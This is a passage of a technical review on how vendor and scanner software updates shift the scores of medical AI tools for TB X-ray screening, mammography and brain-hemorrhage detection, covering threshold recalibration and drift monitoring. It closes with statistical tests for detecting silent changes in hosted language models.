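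These sensitivities are probably too high for all three versions. The researchers collected sputum only from residents who had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5, so they would have missed TB in anyone else. That doesn't affect the main finding, which is how differently the versions classified the same 99 people. Fehr and colleagues also found no sign of the large improvement seen in Dhaka. At thresholds chosen to match a radiologist's sensitivity of about 81%, version 7 had a specificity of 57%, compared with 63% for version 6.

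### Lunit's scores move the other way

Codlin and colleagues compared versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 of Lunit's software on X-rays from 2,708 people screened in Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam. Xpert Ultra, a more sensitive form of the Xpert test, had found TB in 280 of them. Lunit ran both versions itself, without seeing the test results. With the newer version, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

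A threshold of 0.217 gave the old version 90% sensitivity. The table shows the new version's results at that threshold and at a higher one chosen to restore 90% sensitivity.

| | Old version at 0.217 | New version at 0.217 | New version at 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| TB cases found, of 280 | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| False positives per 10,000 people without TB | 5,420 | 7,690 | 5,680 |

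At the same threshold, the share of people without TB who got a false positive rose from 54.2% with the old version to 76.9% with the new one. For every 10,000 people without TB screened, the program would have to collect and test 7,690 samples instead of 5,420, an increase of 2,270.

It would also have found more TB. In the study itself, the unchanged threshold led to 570 more tests, which found 17 more cases, or one for every 34 tests. The old version had found one case for every six tests. A well-funded program might want those 17 cases, but a program whose laboratory is already at capacity would get a backlog, and people with TB would wait longer for their results.

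Ordinary screening would produce fewer false positives than these figures suggest. Most people in the study had given sputum because a radiologist thought their X-ray looked like TB, so the sample contains few of the clearly normal X-rays that make up most of those seen in ordinary screening.

### Why the AUROC misses the problem

Suppose an update changes only the scale, replacing each old score s with g(s), where g is an increasing function. The AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of halved scores, but a program with threshold t now flags people whose old score was at least g⁻¹(t). If the update raises scores, as Lunit's did, keeping the threshold has the same effect as lowering it on the old version. It has the opposite effect if the update lowers scores, as CAD4TB 7 did in KwaZulu-Natal.

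Real updates also change how the software ranks some patients, which is why the AUROC changed. In Ho Chi Minh City and KwaZulu-Natal, however, the change in the scale of the scores had a much larger effect on who got a test.

Even a real rise in AUROC may not help a particular program, because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no program would use. Most of Lunit's improvement came at thresholds that catch between 25% and 75% of cases. Above 75% sensitivity, where screening programs operate, the two versions performed almost identically. After Codlin and colleagues restored 90% sensitivity, the new version's specificity was 43.2%, not significantly different from the old version's 45.8%. A program deciding whether to update would learn more from the specificity at its own target sensitivity than from the AUROC.

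### Recalibrating the threshold

To recalibrate, a TB program runs the new version on stored X-rays from people with known laboratory results, then picks the threshold that gives its target sensitivity among those who had TB. In the Lunit study, 253 of the 280 people with TB scored above 0.480 on the new version, the same number as had scored above 0.217 on the old one. With the higher threshold, the increase in testing was 4% instead of 36%.

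This may take more cases than a small program has. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a program needs about 138 people with TB (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number, citing WHO's toolkit. A program would have to screen nearly 14,000 people to find that many at the rate of TB found in KwaZulu-Natal, so it makes sense to keep the X-rays and results from earlier screening.

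Stored results are incomplete, though, because programs rarely test people who score below the threshold. If the new version gives some of these people high scores, the program can't tell whether they are missed cases or false alarms. Chen and colleagues recommend that programs validating a threshold test either everyone or a random sample of low scorers, and adjust the analysis if they sample.

A program without enough laboratory results could instead choose the threshold that sends the same share of people for testing as before. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) describes a program in Manila that adjusted its starting threshold in roughly this way. The program could handle referrals for up to 35% of the people screened, but a threshold of 25 led to 37.5% being referred. Staff calculated that a threshold of 28 would have referred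 29 of 88 people, or 33%, and switched to it. A sample of 88 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but referrals stayed between 32% and 34% over the following months.

Holding the referral rate constant through an update protects the laboratory from extra work but doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity. In KwaZulu-Natal, version 6 could find 83% of cases by referring 24% of residents, while version 7 had to refer 34% to find 80%. A program that held referrals at 24% through that update would have missed more cases.

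A program also cannot simply borrow a new threshold from a published comparison. CAD4TB 6 came out in 2018 and version 7 in 2021, and Scott and colleagues still described version 7 as the latest available in March 2025. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. From version 6 to version 7, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and specificity at 90% sensitivity rose from 55% to 65%. The thresholds that gave 90% sensitivity differ widely from the ones in Dhaka.

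| Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | CAD4TB 6 | CAD4TB 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaka (Qin and colleagues) | 62 | 50 |
| South Africa and Lesotho (Nzimande and colleagues) | 52 | 21 |
| South African communities (Scott and colleagues) | not tested | 5 |

The differences across each row come from the update, while those down each column, where the software is the same, come from the patients, the equipment and the way each study chose its sample. If a program in Lesotho had copied the 12-point reduction from Dhaka, it would have set its threshold at 40, almost twice what it needed for 90% sensitivity. Version 7 may also be harder to calibrate than version 6. In the study by Nzimande and colleagues, the threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 51 to 54 across X-ray machines with version 6 and from 7 to 39 with version 7, although some machines had few TB cases.

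For the other two products, the published comparisons cover only some of the versions in use. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, used Lunit 3.1.4.111, a version between the two that Codlin and colleagues tested. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, report on screening in Uganda with qXR 3.2 between June 2022 and March 2024. A screening program using one of these versions can't assume its scores match those of a nearby version.

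### People who have had tuberculosis before

TB can leave permanent lung scars that resemble active disease on an X-ray. All the versions discussed here performed worse in people who had had TB before. The updates improved performance most in this group, but it remained worse than in everyone else.

| AUROC | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 and 7, no earlier TB | 0.87 | 0.89 |
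| CAD4TB 6 and 7, earlier TB | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Lunit 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1, no earlier TB | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lunit 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1, earlier TB | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The CAD4TB figures are from Nzimande and colleagues, and the Lunit figures are from Codlin and colleagues. The results for people who have had TB before are somewhat less certain, because Xpert Ultra can give a false positive years after successful treatment.

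Using a single threshold means many unnecessary tests for former TB patients. Chen and colleagues cite a South African evaluation of qXR 3 in which specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87% in people without earlier TB and 37% in people with it. At those rates, the software would flag 13 of every 100 people without active disease in the first group and 63 of every 100 in the second. If more former patients come for screening, false positives will rise even though the software hasn't changed.

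A higher threshold for former patients would reduce these false alarms but could miss TB that has come back. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with earlier ones instead. Separate thresholds for other groups have improved accuracy little so far. In Uganda, setting thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

Older people also gained little from the CAD4TB update. The AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.79 among those aged 60 and over, and from 0.90 to 0.92 among people under 35. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 7 performed about equally well in people with and without HIV, but Scott and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in those without. An overall average doesn't show whether an update has helped the people a program mainly screens, so programs should recalculate sensitivity and specificity for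 their largest groups whenever they recalibrate.

### Noticing an update and preparing for the next one

A shift as large as Lunit's would be easy to notice. In a group like the one in Ho Chi Minh City, the share of people above the threshold would rise from 58% to 79%. Among 100 people screened in a day, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than ten points. To find out whether the software or the patients had changed, the screening program could rescore some of last month's stored X-rays as a frozen test set and compare the results with the original scores. This check needs no laboratory results.

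Programs may need such checks because they can't count on a warning. Qin and colleagues write that vendors roll out new versions to users automatically. Fehr and colleagues report that vendors treat the changes between versions as proprietary, so a program can't tell a faster release from one with a new scoring model. According to Codlin and colleagues, only screening programs' own investigations had so far revealed changes that affect accuracy.

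Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require vendors to disclose what each update changed and explain how users should adapt. Qin and colleagues call for an independent center that quickly tests each new version. The Geneva nonprofit FIND now runs a similar platform, which tests these products on X-rays the vendors don't control. WHO used FIND's results when it approved six products in June 2025 (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). Approval means that a product can perform well enough, but each TB program still has to find its own threshold.

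WHO's draft specification for vendors seeking prequalification (WHO, 2024) asks them to give WHO a log of every version, with its date and a description of the changes. Vendors that rely on tests of an earlier version would have to justify why the results still apply. The draft also says that the instructions for users should cover safe use after a version change. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tuberculosis programs keep explicit control of the version and check performance again after any substantial update.

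Chen and colleagues, who offer the most detailed advice, recommend that a program lock its software version, try each new one in a shadow run, recalibrate, check that the laboratory can handle the expected number of tests, and keep a way to return to the previous version. Codlin and colleagues doubt that many programs will run two versions side by side. For programs with little money, Chen and colleagues propose fewer measures: a record of versions, a count of referrals, periodic laboratory tests on a random sample of people, and a rule agreed in advance for when to investigate. The count of referrals would reveal a shift like Lunit's within days. The random sample matters more for an update like CAD4TB 7, because it is the only one of these measures that can find people with TB whom the software has wrongly cleared.

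## Imaging AI: updates to the scanner's software and to the AI

A scanner's software turns the detector's signal into the image that a radiologist or an AI product reads. When the scanner maker updates that software, the AI's results can change even though the AI vendor has changed nothing. This counts as data drift, but it starts on a particular day, like an AI vendor's update, and the scanner maker may not know that the hospital uses AI.

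### A mammography upgrade that tripled recalls

Researchers ran Mia, a breast cancer AI from the vendor Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening visits from 2016 to 2019 in Grampian, north-east Scotland. The software gives each set of four mammograms a score from 0 to 1, and a score above the threshold means the woman should return for further tests. The researchers used stored images, so the results affected nobody's care.

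Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. After Kheiron calculated a higher threshold from a sample of local results, a second problem became visible. Recalls jumped on four of the five machines, and the headers of the image files, which record details of the equipment, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

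| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The cause is unusually clear. Kheiron did not update Mia during the study, the four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the human reader's recall rate barely changed. A change in the women coming for screening would probably have affected all the machines at once. Separate thresholds for the two software versions (0.27 and 0.43) brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4% for cancers found at screening. Setting these thresholds required known cancers, and so few dated from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more. Noticing the upgrade would have been much easier, since a hospital can log the software version from the image headers every day.

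Google's mammography AI also gave different results on this machine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model, although the two groups of women may also have differed. The team then ran the AI in shadow mode at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. The AI's AUROC was still 0.98, but it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services involved, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

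The team could not wait for cancer outcomes, so it used the recall rate as a stand-in and raised the thresholds after about two weeks. Recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second service's rate was still more than five percentage points above its human reader's, and the target was a gap of at most two. Kelly and colleagues point to newer equipment, a change in how the human readers worked and a different mix of cases, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributed. Such effects are easy to miss because most evaluations test an AI at one site with one device, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) notes.

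A scanner update can also improve an AI's results. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied models that tell malignant breast lumps from benign ones. The models used shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that estimates a lump's stiffness from the speed of waves passing through it. The researchers trained them on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested them on 385 others whom a physician had measured with both the original and updated versions.

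| AUROC | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (regression with joined line segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Both measurements came from the same patients, so the differences must come from the imaging software. The update extended the range of speeds the machine could measure, and the average reading rose from about 3.0 to 4.9 meters per second. Two models improved, presumably because malignant lumps now stood out more. The MARS model's decline only just reached statistical significance, but the model may have handled readings beyond its training range badly. A fourth model was poorly calibrated. These were research models, not commercial products, and the AUROC doesn't measure how such a large rise in the readings would affect performance at a fixed threshold. Still,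 a hospital can't assume that better images will improve its AI's results.

### Restoring the old threshold without patient outcomes

Choosing a new threshold in the usual way requires patients whose diagnosis is known. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that does without them, called unsupervised prediction alignment. (Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron.) It converts the scores from a changed scanner back to the old scale in three steps:

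1. Collect the AI's scores on a reference set, such as the images used to choose the threshold, and on recent images from the changed scanner. For each set, work out what share of the scores falls below each value.
2. Match values that have the same share below them. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.30 and 90% of the recent scores are below 0.45, then 0.45 becomes 0.30. Straight lines fill the gaps between matched values.
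3. Convert each later score from that scanner in the same way and apply the old threshold.

If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of reference and recent scores below s, the converted score is F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)). The conversion keeps patients in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. It holds the share of flagged patients constant at every threshold, which a tuberculosis program can do by hand for one threshold after an update.

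The researchers tested the alignment method on their own mammography model, which was calibrated on Hologic images. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, alignment raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE machines, the index barely changed, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 recent cases were enough to perform the alignment.

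They also simulated an image-processing update by digitally sharpening the images from one scanner, at a site screening 250 women a week. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted suddenly, but alignment, refitted every week on the scores from the previous two weeks, soon restored it. Some delay is unavoidable. In the first week after the update, all the scores used for fitting come from images made before it, so about 250 women would get uncorrected scores. In the second week, half of the scores still do, so the next 250 women would get partly corrected ones. A manufacturer's real update may alter images in more complicated ways than sharpening does.

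### When the disease really has become more common

Alignment assumes that the disease is about as common as before. In the earlier sepsis example, the product flagged 170 of 1,000 patients when 100 were ill, and 240 when 200 were ill. Alignment would cut the total back to 170, as if the equipment had caused the 70 additional flags. If the scores of ill and well patients each follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 67%, and the product would miss 66 ill patients instead of 40. Staff who watched only the number of flags would see nothing unusual. The danger is smaller in breast screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening finds, so even if that rate doubled, there would be few additional high scores.

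Alignment also can't help if the new images make the AI worse at ranking patients, because alignment doesn't change the patients' order. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it, so that staff can look for other explanations.

A later paper, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), presents a method meant to find the cause of a shift automatically. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarize images, with similar images getting similar lists. The method first checks whether recent scores or embeddings differ from those of a reference set. If they do, it uses the scores to estimate how common the disease has become and resamples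 the reference set to match. If the embeddings no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to a change in how common the disease is. If they still differ, it concludes that the images have changed and compares the scores again to judge whether the frequency of disease has changed as well.

The method needs both scores and embeddings. With 250 mammography exams, comparing scores detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while embeddings from any trained network detected at least 80%. Scores worked better for detecting changes in how common a condition was.

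### Monitoring the images themselves

The arrival of COVID-19 was a real test of this kind of monitoring. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A fixed AI model checked each one for 14 findings. About once a month, the researchers compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 earlier ones, using both embeddings and the model's outputs. To judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the two groups together and measured the difference again.

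The model's average AUROC stayed nearly flat through the first wave of the pandemic. The combined test detected the change in the data after a delay, and detected another when the wave ended. The model never changed, so this was data drift. The nearly flat AUROC may have been accurate, because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings and the model may have recognized those as well as before. The hospital would still have wanted the alarm, because a model can't report a disease that was absent from its training data. The AUROC also depended on the accuracy of its reference diagnoses, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and that program could have handled a new disease poorly.

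Smaller changes are harder to detect. In simulations with 500 images per group, the test never detected an increase in the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, it did so only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with images from men. A busy hospital might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

An alarm doesn't prove that patients are at risk. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings inside two chest X-ray models in ways that the models' final layer ignores. Embedding monitoring raised an alarm in all six trials, although the models' answers had not changed. The researchers also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. Embedding monitoring raised an alarm 97% of the time and output monitoring 52%. The average shift in the models'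 predicted probabilities best tracked how much less accurate those probabilities became, while an embedding measure best tracked losses in AUROC. Both models performed poorly on these X-rays even before these changes, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial products.

Embeddings are most useful for finding out where a change came from. If the hospital computes them with its own network and never changes that network, an update to the vendor's AI cannot affect them. The hospital can combine them with a frozen test set of images.

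| What changed | Scores on new patients | Embeddings of new images | Scores on stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner software | Usually shift | Usually shift | Stay the same |
| The vendor's AI | Usually shift | Stay the same | Usually shift |
| How common the disease is | Shift | May shift | Stay the same |

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two British National Health Service trusts. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The trial included no vendor update to detect. The platform looked for images with unusual embeddings and kept a running total of how far each product's positive findings departed from those predicted by patients' age and sex. It raised an alarm when the total suggested that the odds of a positive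 finding had doubled or halved. Most findings stayed stable, and most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix. The team could report these results for only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for just 30 days and the team missed that deadline at the other. A hospital that discovers a change months later will need its old scores, so it should check how long its monitoring system keeps them.

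### Five versions of a mammography AI

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows a commercial product, Celsus Mammography, through five versions. Two of the authors work for the vendor. The product was tested in Moscow, where the testers had a rule for when to repeat an accuracy test. The vendor notified them of each update and documented the changes, so none was silent.

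The team divided updates into architecture changes and code repairs. After an architecture change, they retested the model on 100 mammography studies, half of them with suspicious findings. To pass, a version needed an AUROC of at least 0.81 and could not fall more than 10% below the vendor's figures on any measure. After a code repair, they relied on routine monitoring. This saves work but carries some risk, since the serving software that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 would also have counted as code. The rule also leaves unclear what should happen when a vendor retrains the same architecture on new data.

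| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The first version failed, and the second narrowly passed and went into use. Accuracy improved greatly overall, but not at every step. Between versions 0.16 and 0.17, the number of suspicious studies that the product detected rose from 42 to 46 of 50, while false positives rose from 7 to 11 of 50. Differences of four cases could easily be due to chance. The testers reported their results to the vendor after each round, so some of the improvement may be specific to this test set.

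This kind of test could miss the problem that updates caused in tuberculosis software, because the testers chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity on the test set itself.

For routine monitoring, an expert radiologist rated the product's output each month on a random sample of cases, at first 20 and later 80. The ratings dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of expert in month 15. But the vendor installed version 0.17 in the same month, so the update might have contributed. If both experts had rated some of the same cases, the team could have estimated how much stricter the new expert was.

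### Monitoring brain-hemorrhage detectors

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a Siemens prototype that looks for bleeding on head CT, using the same 996 scans. The newer version found 91 of the 103 hemorrhages, up from 80, but its false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. Overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.4% because scans without bleeding far outnumbered those with it. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have recorded a decline, although many emergency departments would accept 22 more false alarms to catch 11 more hemorrhages.

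Two projects at Stanford University monitor commercial detectors scan by scan. Carey describes the first in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*. A vendor's product had missed bleeding in 206 of the 567 scans that showed it, a sensitivity of 64%. The researchers measured how far each scan's embedding lay from the embeddings of scans the product had correctly cleared. Flagging the more distant scans for another look could raise sensitivity to 75% or 81%, with moderately more false positives.

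The second project, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), trained five models to do the same job as an FDA-cleared product, then counted how many of the five agreed with the product on each scan. The method doesn't need access to the product's internals or a radiologist's diagnosis.

| 2,919 scans | Product right | Product wrong |
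|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product and all five models were wrong together on 138 scans. Fang and colleagues describe this as a small share, about 4% of the total, but it is also 23% of the product's 592 errors. Most of these shared errors involved very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. Disagreement between the product and the models was most useful when the product reported bleeding. Double-checking the positive results that most of the five models contradicted would have improved accuracy, in relative terms, by 4.7% at a prevalence of 30% and by 38% at a prevalence of 5%, with false-alarm rates below 1%. For negative results, the benefit shrank as bleeding became rarer. At a prevalence of 5%, double-checking those that all five models contradicted would have improved accuracy by only 0.41%,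 with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

Neither project tested whether its monitor would detect an update. The five models could probably help detect one, since they stay fixed while the vendor's product changes. If their agreement with the product on new scans suddenly fell, the hospital would have reason to rerun its stored scans. But steady agreement would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, because a scanner update could cause the same errors in the product and the five models.

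## Hosted language models: statistical tests for an unannounced change

Rerunning stored X-rays is a simple way to check imaging software for an update, but hosted language models are harder to check because the same request can produce different text each time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are, and at 0, it should always choose the most likely token.

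To show that a model has changed, a customer has to send the same prompts again and find that this month's answers differ from last month's by more than last month's answers differed from one another. Researchers tried the tests below on general-purpose models, not on clinical products.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered each version as a snapshot, a named model that stays fixed, so the study measured the difference between two known versions and did not uncover a silent update. It was widely shared and seemed to confirm what many users believed in the summer of 2023, that GPT-4 had become worse.

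| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly classed as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers on US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The drop in working programs came from formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which made the testing site reject it. With the marks removed, a higher share of programs worked in June than in March.

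The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had asked about 500 numbers, all prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that neither version could really do the task, since March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite". The revised study, which supplied the figures above, used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a large drop. The two findings may be compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30. More than nine in ten composites in the range have such a factor, so much of the March version's score may have come from easy numbers. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for step-by-step work, and its average answer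 shrank from 638 characters to 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw evidence that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but none that it had lost any ability. They added that a change in behavior can still break a product built on the model. For example, if a vendor's software can only read a medication list in a fixed format, a new version of the model that formats the list differently could leave the field empty, even if the model is just as capable as before.

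The study also included a simple control for randomness. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of its answers to an opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from the new version. The formal tests make the same kind of comparison and attach a probability to it.

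### Model equality testing: comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the text of the answers. The customer chooses a set of prompts, collects and saves several answers to each, and later collects a second batch for the same prompts. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the old model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the corresponding probability for the current model. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the set and every possible answer.

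Counting how often each answer occurs would reveal little, because long answers almost never repeat word for word. Gao and colleagues instead measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages, each taken over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

MMD = (similarity of two old answers) + (similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (similarity of an old and a new answer)

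If the model hasn't changed, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose two old answers share 20 of 50 tokens on average, two new answers share 22, and an old and a new answer share 18. The statistic is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6.

To judge whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the customer pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the statistic for each split, as the Mississauga researchers did with X-rays. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the customer rejects the null hypothesis. This rule should raise a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues mostly used another procedure, which draws many fresh samples from the reference model, and measured false alarm rates of 4% to 7% across eight models. A customer can't draw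 fresh samples from a model that a silent update has replaced, but random splitting performed about as well in the same experiments.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would catch a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were compression to lower precision and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Results varied greatly between models. The test always caught 8-bit compression of Llama 3 70B, but caught it only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, the smallest amount tried.

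Many hosts return plain text, so the customer must compare characters instead of tokens, which weakens the test. For Llama 3 8B, the power to detect 8-bit compression fell from 79% to 30%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt raised the power to 96%, and Gao and colleagues estimate that this costs less than $5 per test.

The similarity measure compares each position separately, so it can miss a change in how answers combine. Suppose the old model answered two questions about a patient with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, and the new one answers "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" the other half. Each position still has "yes" half the time, so the expected value of the statistic is zero even though the two models never give the same pair of answers. The measure can also make nearly identical notes look different, because an extra word near the start of a long note shifts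 everything after it.

### Log probability tracking: one token and its probabilities

Some hosts return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. These probabilities carry much more information than the one token the software sampled. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used them to build a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply.

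The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the host processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may send successive requests to different hardware. The null hypothesis is therefore that the old and new log probabilities come from the same distribution, not that they are identical. The customer sends the letter N times in each period and averages the log probability of each token i, which gives ā_i for the first period and b̄_i for the second. With n different tokens, the test statistic is the average absolute difference:

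S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

If three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and S, their mean, is 0.14. Hosts return log probabilities for only the top few tokens, so when a token is missing from a reply, the test assigns it the lowest log probability in that reply. The test again splits the pooled replies at random to estimate how large S would be by chance.

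The customer sets the false alarm rate by choosing the cutoff, but the usual 5% is impractical for frequent testing because an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year. The random splits are also valid only if conditions are alike in both periods apart from any update. If one batch comes from a busy afternoon and the other from a quiet night, the difference in server load might shift the averages.

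### B3IT: prompts on which two tokens are tied

Most hosts don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need them, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It looks for prompts where two tokens are equally likely to come first in the model's response, then checks whether they remain equally likely.

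When two tokens have tied scores, the model's output at low temperatures is very sensitive to small changes in those scores. If the scores differ by g, the first token appears with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied and an update moves them apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a very large number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%. If the scores had differed by 1 before the update, the first token would have appeared every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update.

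Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations in how hosts process requests. To find ties, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. The customer then sends each one 50 more times and records which tokens appear.

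The null hypothesis is that the set of tokens the model can produce for each prompt has not changed. The simplest form of the test rejects this if any token appears in one batch of answers but not the other. With two tied tokens and n new answers, chance alone can cause a false alarm by making all the new answers identical, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^n. That is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. A missed change is much less likely. If an update breaks the tie, the test misses it only if all 50 original answers were the same token.

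Collecting ten answers to each of several prompts would make every check more expensive. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used three answers to each of five prompts and replaced the simple rule with a distance. For each prompt, they added up the absolute differences between each token's old and new share of the answers and halved the total. They then averaged the results over the five prompts. If a prompt's answers used to split evenly between two tokens and are now always the same one of the two, its distance is 0.5. The false alarm rate depends on the distance the customer sets as the threshold for an alarm.

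### Cost and sensitivity

The table gives the cost of running each method every hour for a year at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1.

| | Model equality testing | Log probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer must receive | Text of the answers | Log probabilities | First token at temperature 0 |
| Requests per hour | 25 | 1 | 15 |
| Cost per year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
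| Least fine-tuning detected | 42 steps | 1 step | 1 step |

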